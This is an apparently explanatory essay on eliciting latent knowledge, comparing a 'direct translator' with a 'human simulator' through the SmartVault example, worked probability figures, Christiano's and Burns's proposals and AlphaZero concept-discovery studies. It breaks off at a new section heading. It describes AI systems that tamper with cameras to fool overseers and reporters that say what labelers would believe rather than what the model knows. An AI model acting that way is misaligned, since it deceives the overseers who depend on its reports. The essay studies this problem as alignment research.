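# Whether a Direct Translator and a Human Simulator Already Disagree in Current AI Models

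## The two reporters and what makes their answers differ

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a machine-learning model to report what it has learned about the world when its ordinary outputs omit some of it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. The problem is difficult because people teach models to answer questions by writing down answers and adjusting the model until its answers match theirs. A model that matches them by reporting what it has itself worked out is a direct translator, while one that matches them by working out what the people would say is a human simulator.

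The two reporters give different answers only to questions on which the model and the people disagree, and it is disputed how many such questions exist for current models. Christiano and colleagues left open whether large language models think mostly in human concepts or partly in quite alien ones. The distinction is still in use, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates it in support of a method that trains language models under oversight of varying quality, to draw out knowledge that the models have before they reliably express it.

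### The SmartVault

The standard example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera, but an AI system operates the actuators because the useful combinations of actions are too complicated for the owner to follow. The system's main component is a *predictor*, a model trained to take the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predict the footage that would result. People judge the predicted footage, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted footage the second model rates highest.

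The search selects action sequences only by how good the footage looks. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera so it keeps showing a diamond, scores as well as one that stops the thief. Christiano and colleagues think it would be sensible for the owner to install more cameras, but they don't want safety to depend on an AI system failing to find a way around the sensors.

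They argue that the predictor nonetheless "knows" about the tampering. It correctly forecast that the camera would show a diamond after the diamond was gone, and it could hardly have done so unless its internal state somehow reflected the tampering. They don't define knowledge formally. Their informal test is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and that this tracking is part of why the model predicts well. This sense of the word is fairly modest and does not require the model to be conscious.

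To get at that knowledge, the owner can attach a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions in human language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The owner trains the reporter on answers from a *labeler*, a person who watches footage and writes down what happened. The labeler can't be trusted to detect sophisticated tampering, so the training set includes only easy situations, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The owner hopes that a reporter that answers well in easy situations will also answer well in hard ones.

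### Two functions that fit the same labels

Write $z$ for the predictor's internal state once it has processed the footage and the actions, and $q$ for a question. Write $o(z)$ for the observations that the state contains, meaning the actions and the footage, predicted footage included. Let $c$ be a translation from the predictor's state into the labeler's concepts, let $I$ be the inference by which the labeler gets from observations to beliefs, and let $A$ be the step from beliefs to an answer. Then

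$$\text{direct translator: } T(z,q) = A(c(z),\,q)$$

$$\text{human simulator: } S(z,q) = A(I(o(z)),\,q)$$

Both reporters fill in a set of beliefs expressed in the labeler's concepts, then end with the same step. The translator fills in what the labeler *should* believe given everything in the predictor's state, while the simulator fills in what the labeler *would* believe after seeing the footage.

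Christiano and colleagues illustrate this by treating the predictor and the labeler as Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, and with probabilities attached. The labeler's net might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The translation $c$ then searches the points for the diamond and sets the labeler's variable to match. The simulator doesn't use those points. It extracts the footage from the predictor's state, runs a copy of the labeler's net on it and reads off the conclusion. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real trained models are messier than Bayes nets, but they think a method that fails in the clean case is unlikely to work in the messier one.

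The form of $S$ alone implies that the human simulator must give identical answers in any two situations that produce identical footage and actions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 proposed solutions, describes two such situations. In the first, the diamond is safe, and in the second, someone has hacked the camera and taken it. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers yes in both situations, while the direct translator answers yes in the first and no in the second.

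The labeler is always right on the easy training situations, so $T$ and $S$ give the same answers there and the labels don't favor either one. Which one training produces therefore depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training procedure to settle on some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well. An earlier essay, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, called the pair the "intended" and "instrumental" policies. Its instrumental policy is a little broader than $S$ because it covers any policy that games the training objective, of which predicting the labeler is the most natural example.

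### Knowledge gaps and ontology mismatches

Discussions of ELK often conflate two ways a model can be ahead of its labeler. In a *knowledge gap*, the model has a better-founded answer to some question than the labeler does. In an *ontology mismatch*, the model's ontology, the set of concepts it uses to represent the world, differs from the labeler's.

A knowledge gap can exist without a mismatch in concepts. Everyone involved in the SmartVault understands "diamond", "pedestal" and "the camera is showing a fake picture", but the labeler can't see that the picture is fake. Christiano and colleagues give a simpler example that involves no AI. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of. An attacker considers numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An equally clever observer considers 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign that anyone used them and concludes that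 nobody touched the camera. The two people share every concept, and the attacker could correct the observer in one sentence, but until then they would give opposite answers when asked whether anyone had tampered with the camera. In the same way, a model that had learned every human concept and no others could know something its labeler doesn't, and then the translator and the simulator would disagree.

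An ontology mismatch makes $c$ longer and slower, so it affects which reporter the training procedure selects. The clearest demonstration in the 2021 report uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The imaginary humans in this world see only the number of live cells in blocks of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. To answer a question about that object, the translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, while the simulator needs only the rules by which people expect objects to behave. As the patterns get larger, the translator's storage grows in proportion to the number of cells, and the simulator's rules grow more slowly. Past some size the simulator is the simpler function, and a training procedure that favors simplicity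 will select it. The same holds for computing time. Yet the humans in this world may be able to identify most objects correctly from the counts, and on those objects the two reporters agree despite the mismatch.

So the mismatch and the set of disagreements can each be large when the other is absent. Training can also favor the simulator for reasons other than a mismatch. Christiano's essay *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* points out that a model that already predicts human behavior can reuse that machinery for the simulator, adding only a pointer to "whatever the labeler would write". The translator needs rules that encode the meaning of natural language in terms of the model's internal state. The essay illustrates this with unmeasured figures of 1,000 bits for the simulator and 10,000 for the translator, on top of a shared world model of a trillion bits. The worry applies to any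 model that is good at predicting people, whatever concepts it uses.

In practice the two kinds of gap may well occur together. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through a fact about transistors that no person knows. The labeler lacks the concept and therefore the answer, but anybody can still ask and understand the question that matters, which is whether the diamond is in the room. A mismatch in concepts can also make the question itself unclear. If people explain flu by "miasma" and the model by viruses, "Was there miasma at the party?" may have no clearly right answer. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside in their 2021 report and ask only for honest answers to questions that already mean something to the person asking.

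### Which human the simulator imitates

"What a human would say" is ambiguous, since humans differ in what they know. Three readings matter, and each picks out a different *reference human*:

- **The actual labeler** is the person whose answers went into the training set.
- **The best expert** is the one person who knows most about the matter.
- **Any human at all** pools everybody's knowledge, so that a question counts against the simulator only if no person anywhere has the answer.

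The *disagreement set* is the set of questions on which the translator and the simulator give different answers. Its size depends heavily on whose knowledge the simulator is taken to reproduce, even when the model and its abilities stay the same. In the software example, using invented figures, the predictor recognizes 120 equally common ways of tampering with the camera. The labeler checks for 3 of them, the best expert checks for 60, and all people together know of 100. A simulator of the labeler therefore misses 117 of the 120, a simulator of the expert misses 60, and a simulator of humanity's pooled knowledge misses 20.

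The 2021 report goes through a similar but not identical series of steps. Christiano and colleagues first suppose that an ordinary observer writes the labels. They then have the person who planned the tampering write them, which exposes a simulator of the observer because it makes mistakes that the labels don't contain. But a stronger simulator, which performs the best inference possible with human concepts, still fits the labels. Next they let AI assistants teach the labeler new science, but a simulator of the best-informed labeler fits those labels too. Better labels shrink the disagreement set at each step, but this doesn't show that it ever becomes empty. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* tries to make use of the differences between better and worse labels. It proposes a simple labeling process alongside a more careful one that uses extra recordings, several people and AI help.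 Cases where the two labels differ then count against a reporter that merely copies the simple one.

People therefore talk past each other when one says that a model knows nothing new and another says that its labelers can't check it. The first person is talking about any human, while the second is talking about the actual labelers, whom a human simulator learns to copy.

### How often the two disagree: a worked example

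Suppose the labeler is right on 90% of a large set of yes/no questions and the model is right on 95%. Suppose also that the translator always reports the model's own answer and the simulator always predicts the labeler's answer correctly. How often the two reporters disagree then depends on how much the labeler's and the model's errors overlap, which can't be determined from their accuracy alone.

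| Relation between the errors | Both right | Only the model right | Only the labeler right | Both wrong | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 85.5% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 14% |
| The model errs only where the labeler errs | 90% | 5% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Training keeps only questions that both get right | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the model's and the labeler's errors are independent, the model is right and the labeler wrong on 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of the questions, and the reverse holds on 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. Exactly one of them is therefore right on 14% of the questions. The simulator gives the better answer on the 4.5% where the labeler is right, because the direct translator honestly reports the model's state and that state is mistaken. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter needs *ground truth*, the correct answer established independently of both the model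 and the labeler.

If the model errs only where the labeler errs, the reporters disagree on 5% of questions, the lowest figure these accuracies allow, and the model is right on all of them. (The highest figure is 15%, when their errors never coincide.) The model and the labeler are both wrong on another 5%. Two wrong answers to a yes/no question are the same answer, so the reporters agree there and comparing them would not reveal a problem.

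If the owner trains a reporter on all such questions, including those the labeler gets wrong, the simulator matches 100% of the labels. The translator matches 86% when the model's and labeler's errors are independent, and 95% when the model errs only on questions the labeler also gets wrong. Training therefore favors the simulator, provided that the labeler's mistakes follow a pattern. Random mistakes give it no advantage, since no reporter can predict them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an "evaluation simulator", the paper's broader term for the human simulator.

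Removing the labeler's mistakes does not quite make both reporters match every label. With independent errors, the translator still disagrees with 5% of the remaining labels, all of them correct, because the model itself is wrong in those cases. Both reporters match every label only when the training set also leaves out the model's mistakes, as in the last row of the table, and the labels then no longer distinguish them. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume this situation because they think people can probably get labeling errors low enough. For instance, they suggest penalizing a reporter only for answers that are unambiguously worse than an alternative. They add that if training had even a slight built-in bias toward the translator, it could tolerate a small number of bad labels. A method that needed 10,000 examples, for example, could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000.

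Even perfect training labels don't rule out the simulator. A second theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but some outside it. If the training procedure is indifferent among the robustly capable agents, it may output the simulator. Experiments are needed to measure how large this risk is for a given model and training method.

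### Four questions to put to any case

Christiano and colleagues count a reporter's answer as a clear failure when the model understands the question, the answer is plainly wrong and the model knows that it is wrong. To find out whether a current system, be it a chess engine or a language model, could fail in this way, one has to ask a little more:

1. Does the model hold an answer that the reference human lacks or rejects?
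2. Can the question be put in human terms?
3. Can the model predict the human's answer, mistakes included?
4. Has anyone tested a reporter trained on human labels on questions where the translator and the simulator part?

The first question is whether the model knows something people don't, and the answer can depend on which person it is compared with. Answering it also requires ground truth, because a model that disagrees with people may just be wrong. The second question is whether a mismatch between the model's ontology and the human one causes problems. A model may choose better moves or diagnoses than any person and still have no internal representation that corresponds to a question a person could ask. A translator would then have no honest answer to give.

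Third, a human simulator needs a model of the human. If a system was never trained on data that reflects human opinions, the reporter can't simulate them unless it learns to do so from the labels during its own training, which Christiano and colleagues consider possible. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text that reflects what people believe, including their false beliefs, so it starts with most of what a human simulator needs.

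If the answers to the first three questions are yes, the disagreement set is not empty. The failure requires this, because it doesn't matter which reporter the owner has if both give the same answers. But a non-empty disagreement set does not show that training produces the simulator. According to *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, many machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about AI expect some training strategy to make capable enough models report their beliefs honestly. Their expectation and Christiano's worry predict the same behavior on every question that the labeler and the model both get right. To distinguish them, a test has to train a reporter on human labels and then score it against ground truth on questions where the model is right and the labeler would be wrong.

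## The argument that models trained on human text cannot yet show a difference

It may be that nobody can run such a test yet, because the questions it needs hardly exist. A language model learns from what people have written. If it picks up people's concepts and roughly people's knowledge along the way, a direct translator attached to it would answer much as a human simulator would. In steps, the argument is:

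1. A model that learns to predict human text learns the concepts in which people wrote it.
2. Current models know little that no human knows.
3. The training text is full of honest answers from informed people, so answers of that kind come easily to the model.
4. So the direct translator and the human simulator agree almost everywhere, and experiments on current models can't show which one a training method produces.

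This argument combines points made mainly by two people, who both limited their claims to the models of the day. Christiano (2021), in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, was writing about systems like GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020. Burns (2022), in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, also used GPT-3 as his example of a current model.

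One point in favor of the argument applies to strong models as well as weak ones. If a model can predict that a reliable expert would say yes, it has good evidence that the answer is yes. Suppose a question starts at even odds and the expert is right 95% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. Predicting that she would say yes moves the odds to 19 to 1. The model will then conclude no only if it has evidence she hasn't weighed that favors no by more than 19 to 1. With a hurried labeler who is right 60% of the time, the evidence only has to favor no by more than 1.5 to 1. A model that predicts experts well should therefore disagree with them rarely, and far more often with the people who write its labels.

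### Christiano's French experiment

In his post, Christiano asks whether a model that learns to answer honestly where people can check will also answer honestly where they can't. He thought experiments could begin at once, on a task he calls "unsupervised" translation. An experimenter starts with a model like GPT-3 that has learned to predict both English and French sentences without a large set of translations, and trains it further to answer English questions about French sentences. The model must have learned a good deal about what French sentences mean, since it uses that to predict the next word, and it can write in English.

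Suppose the labelers can check grammar in a textbook and word meanings in a dictionary but can't judge tone. They train the model on grammar and word meanings, and bilingual speakers then grade its answers about tone, which nobody corrected in training. Christiano adds that the labelers can reward answers about tone for being the right kind of answer. A labeler who can't say whether a French author is angry or sad can still see that "en colère means 'angry'" doesn't answer a question about tone.

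| | Grammar | Word meanings | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses this knowledge to predict text | yes | yes | yes |
| Labelers reward plausible answers | yes | yes | yes |
| Labelers reward accurate answers | yes | yes | no |

The experiment measures whether the model still answers questions about tone accurately. Christiano guessed that it wouldn't if the labelers trained it only on subjects they could check, but that adding the plausibility reward would make accurate answers much more likely. That reward rules out models that give wildly implausible answers about tone, leaving those that answer truthfully and those that make up convincing answers. He put the chance of a strong positive result at around 50%.

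He also suggested keeping the subject fixed, for example grammar, and comparing a model trained with grammar labels to one trained without them. This is cleaner than comparing different subjects, which may differ in difficulty. The same design works for holding out a third language, a harder reading level or a different kind of text.

A direct translator and a human simulator can disagree when the model knows more than the person who labeled its training data, even if it knows little that *no* human knows. Here the labeler is an English speaker with a French dictionary, and the model very likely knows more than that person about the tone of French sentences. The disagreement set for this labeler is therefore large, even for GPT-3. The argument that current models cannot show a difference would hold only if the simulator copied people at their best informed, but training on labels produces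 a simulator of whoever wrote the labels.

Christiano nonetheless didn't expect to see the simulator in this experiment. He believed that the instrumental policy, "tell humans what they want to hear", would eventually be a severe problem, but not in systems like GPT-3. He didn't argue for this in the post. He expected more mundane failures of generalization to appear first, which would give researchers ordinary problems to work on. If existing systems generalized well, he would see the instrumental policy as the main remaining reason for pessimism.

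He worried more about how to interpret a success. He wrote that honest answers to questions about French sentences closely resemble text the model saw in training, while convincing nonsense about French sentences does not. A model might therefore answer honestly because its training text had made honest answers easy. The same method would fail on tasks that no human understands, because the text contains no honest answers about them.

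His worry supports a different conclusion from the fourth step above. The two reporters give different answers about French tone, and an experimenter can see which one she has, but a good result may not carry over to the cases people care about. Christiano pictured those cases as another row of columns: questions people can answer quickly, questions they can answer with careful thought, questions they can answer only after a thorough analysis that catches their mistakes, and questions they never get right. Training covers every column except the last, so there are only a few jumps between columns to learn from. He was unsure whether held-out French tone resembles that last column. He suggested that anyone who thought it didn't could start with harder material, such as technical translation that most bilingual people can't do.

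The premise about honest answers also has a weakness that his post doesn't discuss. Human text contains plenty of confident errors, flattery, and answers written to please. So the text that makes honest answers easier to learn also makes a human simulator easier to learn, and it isn't obvious in advance which of the two reporters a given set of labels will produce.

To avoid relying on human text, Christiano proposed a model that learns to play Go and to answer questions in English at the same time. The experimenter would train it to answer some kinds of question about its games ("Is this group alive or dead?") and hold out others, such as what it thinks its opponent will do. He also mentioned a system that plays the video game StarCraft and then explains what is happening, without having read anything about StarCraft. That system's knowledge would come from play, so it couldn't answer honestly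 just by producing a familiar kind of sentence.

### Burns's guess

Burns and three co-authors had just published a method for finding a true-or-false signal in a language model's activations without human labels. In his companion post, Burns guessed that the models of the time represented only features corresponding very roughly to "what a human would say is true", and that later models that were better than people would also represent what the model itself takes to be true. He said this difference could be important.

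If he was right about the models of 2022, the case for agreement is stronger than the four steps suggest. A direct translator would have nothing to translate except the model's picture of human opinion. The two reporters would then agree even on questions that people get wrong, and no choice of labels would separate them. But his claim was a guess. Burns said his paper did not show that existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, or that anyone could tell a model's beliefs from what a human would say, in current or future models.

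Burns expected a separate feature to appear later because of a thought experiment. A prompt contains several very hard questions, whose answers a future model knows and no person does, along with the right answers. A good predictor of text should continue the pattern and answer the next question correctly. Tracking whether the speaker is telling the truth helps it do that, much as tracking a writer's mood helps it predict the writer's next sentence. Burns concluded that a capable enough model would probably come to represent truth, or that developers could easily get it to with suitable prompts or small changes to training.

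He also raised the problem that a model might have superhuman beliefs it never connects to language. His example was MuZero, a game-playing system whose superhuman concepts have no link to words.

Suppose a model does end up with both features. Burns suggested telling them apart with questions too hard for any person, an idea he credited to Beth Barnes. On those questions, the "what a human would say" feature should be near 50/50, since the human doesn't know, while the model's own belief should be a confident yes or no. A commenter pointed out that people can be confident and wrong, particularly when they are being deceived and think they have all the relevant information. The owner of the SmartVault, who sees a diamond on the screen, is in that position. Burns's test works for questions people know they can't answer, which are less dangerous than the ones they answer confidently and get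 wrong.

### Whether truth stays simple to read

In the discussion under Burns's post, one commenter was hesitant to draw lessons from language models about what happens once a model passes human level. Language models are trained on human-level text, so an experiment on them can't treat human level as just another point on a scale. The commenter wanted to know whether methods like Burns's work on something like a Go system, which has not read a large number of true sentences.

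Burns and the commenter agreed on quite a lot. If a model represents truth in a simple way, so that a weighted sum of its activations gives the answer, then answering honestly is much simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in the 2021 report, and the commenter thought it would be relatively easy to extract the model's beliefs. Burns suspected that current models store "what a human would say" in roughly this way, and he took the commenter to agree. The commenter had a much less clear picture of why a model that understands things people don't would represent claims in natural language so simply. On this view, what matters is how hard it is to decode the model's view of a claim, compared with how hard it is for a reporter to use everything the model knows to produce whichever answer scores best in training.

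The commenter thought there was a better than even chance that reporting the truth is the simpler of the two, "at least for some time past human level", and added that what would have to happen for every approach to fail seems kind of crazy. Burns gave his own hypothesis a probability of about 75 to 80%, mostly because it lets developers prompt or modify the model. He guessed that the commenter might be at 60%.

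Burns and the commenter gave similar figures, but for different claims. Burns's hypothesis is true if the model represents whether a sentence is true, or if a developer can easily get it to. The commenter's requires that reading this out be easier than gaming the training signal. A model could represent truth in a form so scattered that decoding it is harder than predicting the labeler. Burns would then be right, and training could still produce the human simulator. Neither had data on a language model past human level.

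A later training method relies on a similar assumption. Barak, Wu and colleagues train a model to produce a second output, a "confession", which they reward only for honesty. The model keeps whatever reward it earned on the original task even if it admits to cheating. They expect honest confessions mainly because they think telling the truth is easier than making up an elaborate lie. That may well be true, but a human simulator doesn't need an elaborate lie. It needs to predict what the labeler would believe, and language models have had a lot of training in that kind of prediction.

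### The evidence on human and model concepts

Burns gives a general reason to think that a model's concepts resemble human ones. Training rewards features that help with prediction, and in human text these include syntax and sentiment, both of which language models learn. Researchers have also found correlates of human ideas such as king safety in chess engines. A later reviewer, commenting under Burns's post, drew a similar lesson from his paper, that simple probes recover prominent features well and that some truth-like feature stands out on many simple datasets. But the reviewer doubted that language models contain an actual "truth" vector and noted that Burns's method may pick up a different prominent feature.

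The first counterargument comes from a 2021 report in which Christiano and colleagues consider the forms an ontology mismatch might take. The simplest is a difference in physics, where people think in terms of solid objects and a model thinks in terms of atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this case useful for making up examples but don't think it very likely. A model might also work at a higher level than people do, using principles about memes and sociology to predict the long run without reference to what any individual wants or believes.

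"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is most concerned about mismatches between human and model concepts that are too messy to describe as higher or lower levels of anything. It gives existing language models as an example, saying that anyone who looks inside one will recognize some of the computation but fail to recognize quite a lot of it. People may just not have worked it all out yet, but the report also considers it possible that some of the computation has no short explanation, and that models will become less comprehensible as they reach and pass human ability. People could still get predictions out of such a model, but it would be increasingly unclear whether its words explained its own beliefs or only forecast what a human would say. This isn't much evidence, since a failure to interpret the computation is compatible with both possibilities, but it does count against treating shared concepts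 as settled.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will need new words for machine concepts. They assume that humans and machines divide up the world differently. In their view, some concepts belong only to people, some belong only to machines, and even those that seem shared would turn out to differ on close inspection.

Hewitt and colleagues' most helpful example is the "sentiment neuron", a single activation that OpenAI researchers reported in 2017. It matched human judgments of sentiment reasonably well on a standard set of labeled sentences. Hewitt's group would rather give it its own name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. They think researchers are biased toward finding human-like things in networks. The tools add to the problem, because a probe trained on human sentiment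 labels can measure how well a model's activations fit the human category but cannot find a category that nobody labeled. Searches of this kind give evidence that many human concepts have some counterpart in the model, but very little evidence about what else the model represents.

Still, a difference in concepts isn't always a knowledge gap. Suppose the sentiment neuron and a group of readers disagree about whether a sentence is cheerful. People settle what counts as cheerful, so the neuron must be responding to something slightly different, and a translator would have no better answer to pass on. Hewitt and colleagues also grant that existing words may be enough to describe any machine concept, though the description would be long and cumbersome. If so, a mismatch in concepts would make honest answers longer but not impossible.

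Hewitt and colleagues also argue against the view that the gap will close by itself. That view extrapolates from how fast models have gone from barely coherent paragraphs to good poetry and code. They reply that current models behave oddly. For example, one meaningless word in a prompt can change the response drastically. Such oddities show that a model processes its input differently from a reader, but they don't show that it has information the reader lacks.

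Their other reply is that a machine that outperforms people will probably widen the gap, because it can do things that people, by definition, don't yet know how to do. This reply matters more for ELK, but its examples are AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Neither learned from ordinary prose, so they don't show how far a model that did will drift from the people who wrote that prose.

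### Shared concepts and different verdicts

Even if the premise about shared concepts is true, the two reporters can disagree, as the attacker and the observer did about the hacked camera. For example, a company might want to know whether two invoices bill it twice for the same work. The labeler and the model mean the same thing by "duplicate" and agree on how strong each clue is as evidence. In this example, one pair in ten is a duplicate, which is odds of 1 to 9, and each matching detail is twice as likely if the pair is a duplicate as if it isn't, independently of the others.

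The labeler has time to check two details. Both match, which moves the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%, and she answers no. The model has all six details in front of it, and all six match. Its odds are 64 to 9, or about 88%, and its answer is yes. A direct translator says yes. A human simulator works out which details she would check and says no. (The figures are invented, but any case in which one party reads more than the other has this shape.)

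A colleague with a free afternoon could check all six details and would side with the model, so nothing here is beyond human knowledge. Language models are especially good at reading a lot of text quickly, so gaps of this kind should be far more common than cases where the model knows something the best expert doesn't. There are also signs that labelers are sometimes less capable than the models they supervise. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained a chat assistant without human labels, and it outperformed a similar one trained with human supervision. That could mean the model knew things the labelers didn't, or only that it applied a shared idea of helpfulness more consistently than they did.

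### What changes with a model far better than GPT-3

The models of 2026 are far ahead of GPT-3, and the premises don't all suffer equally from that.

The premise most open to challenge is that models know little that no human knows. This doesn't follow from training on human text. Burns imagines a model that predicts news articles from their publication dates and comes to predict *future* articles very well. To do this, the model has to forecast events, and in an important sense it would end up with a better picture of the world than any journalist. The same applies to text that reports how some action turned out, because people write down many things they could not have predicted themselves.

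The premise about honest answers is stronger. A stronger model has at least as many honest answers to learn from, and it's probably better at telling the informed ones from the rest. But these answers cover only what humans know. Burns's prompt of hard questions and right answers would get past that limit, but it requires right answers that nobody knows yet. This is feasible where the answer comes out later or a machine can check it. Human text also doesn't record what a model did in its own work a minute ago, which Barak and colleagues train models to report in confessions.

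Nobody knows how far models will share human concepts as they improve. Christiano and colleagues thought models might become harder to understand. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and model concepts to widen, while the people they argue against expect it to close. The invoice example shows that the disagreement set can be large whichever of them is right. The dispute matters more for predicting which reporter training will select.

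As models improve, a direct translator has something new to report, but a human simulator also predicts its labelers more accurately, including their mistakes. An experiment that was pointless on GPT-3 could therefore become possible and risky at around the same time. Christiano and colleagues half expected this. One of their reasons for working on theory in 2021 was that models were still too weak for some of the experiments, and they worried that people might urgently need the answers soon after those experiments became straightforward.

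## Chess engines and medical image models: knowledge learned without human text

The argument from shared text applies only to models that learned from text. Other models have learned from self-play or measurements, and some can do things that no person could do before. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Networks that classify medical images can learn from pictures paired with recorded facts about the patients instead of doctors' opinions. Christiano had this kind of knowledge in mind when he proposed training one model on both Go and English.

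### A chess concept that champions lack

AlphaZero's neural network takes a chess position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who is winning. A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, then uses those outputs to explore possible continuations and choose one line of play.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many close matches between human chess concepts and representations that the network developed during training. So a model can come to share many human concepts without training on human text. But a search that starts from human concepts can't find any other concepts the model may have learned.

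Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. To decide where in the network to look, they ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through it and counted how many independent directions the activations span. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games span 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The raw boards span almost the same number (728 and 730), so the difference arises inside the network. This only hints that AlphaZero has concepts humans lack, since an extra direction needn't correspond to an idea that anyone could use.

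The search tree supplies the raw material for finding concepts. For any position, it contains the line that AlphaZero chose and other lines that it rated as worse. Write $z^{+}_{t}$ for a layer's activations $t$ moves into the chosen line, and $z^{-}_{t}$ for the activations at the same point in a worse line. The concept is the vector $v$ that solves

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z^{+}_{t}\ \ge\ v\cdot z^{-}_{t}\quad\text{for all } t\le T$$

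The vector $v$ is a direction along which the chosen line scores higher than the worse line at every step. The norm $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, and keeping it small leaves most of them at zero. For example, if one of the layer's 16,384 numbers were always higher in the chosen line, $v$ could pick out that number alone. The zero vector satisfies the inequality as written, so in practice the chosen line has to score higher by some margin. Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece. They also add worse lines that branch off later, which makes it harder for an accidental direction to satisfy every constraint.

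This procedure uses no human labels, and most of the ideas it finds are either familiar or apply to only one position. To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late, Schut's group used only positions where two versions of the system, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. With a 75-point gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker.

They then checked whether each concept was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. They kept a concept only if this training improved the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. Fifty passes over a small set of examples brought the student to a level that would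 have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

The last filter is for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error however many directions they allowed, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates survive both filters. "Novel" here means absent from the games that grandmasters played, as AlphaZero's network encodes them, so a grandmaster may understand a "novel" idea without having had occasion to play it.

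### Four grandmasters

All four players were current or former holders of a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase they solved puzzles unaided. In the second they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and in the third they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concepts in words.

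In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster puts a bishop on e3, a natural move that develops a piece and controls the center. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreats to e3. The pawn that Black has moved no longer shelters the black king, so the detour helps White even though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and stand better. If the pawn hadn't moved, the same sacrifice would lose.

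| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

The journal article gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which doesn't follow from its count of 7 out of 15. The gain does follow from the 44% in the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). That percentage would be 7 out of 16.

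Every player improved overall, but it's hard to know what to make of that. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Whole-number changes that fit these figures have a standard error of at least 0.3, so the average gain is less than three standard errors above zero, not the seven implied by the reported standard error. That is still some evidence of a gain, but much weaker.

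The gain also doesn't show that the players learned the concepts, because the study had no control group. The puzzles in the third phase may have been easier. The players may also have noticed, after seeing a dozen solutions, that AlphaZero often plays quiet, odd-looking moves, and started to look for them. Schut's group raise both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept, though they think top players are less open to priming because they already look for unobvious moves. For the student networks, they did include a control, taught on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A second group of grandmasters taught that way would have shown whether the players learned the concepts or only AlphaZero's general style, but there are few grandmasters of this strength to recruit.

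A solution counts as correct if it matches AlphaZero's move. This is reasonable because AlphaZero is so much stronger than any person, but it means the study measured agreement with AlphaZero and had no ground truth for individual positions.

Before any teaching, championship-level players chose a different move from AlphaZero's on 39 of 52 puzzles (75%). Schut's group selected puzzles whose best moves are hard to see, so this rate doesn't measure how often champions and AlphaZero disagree in ordinary positions. It does show that positions where they disagree are easy to find, even when the human is close to the best there is.

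### Reading a patient's sex from a photograph of the eye

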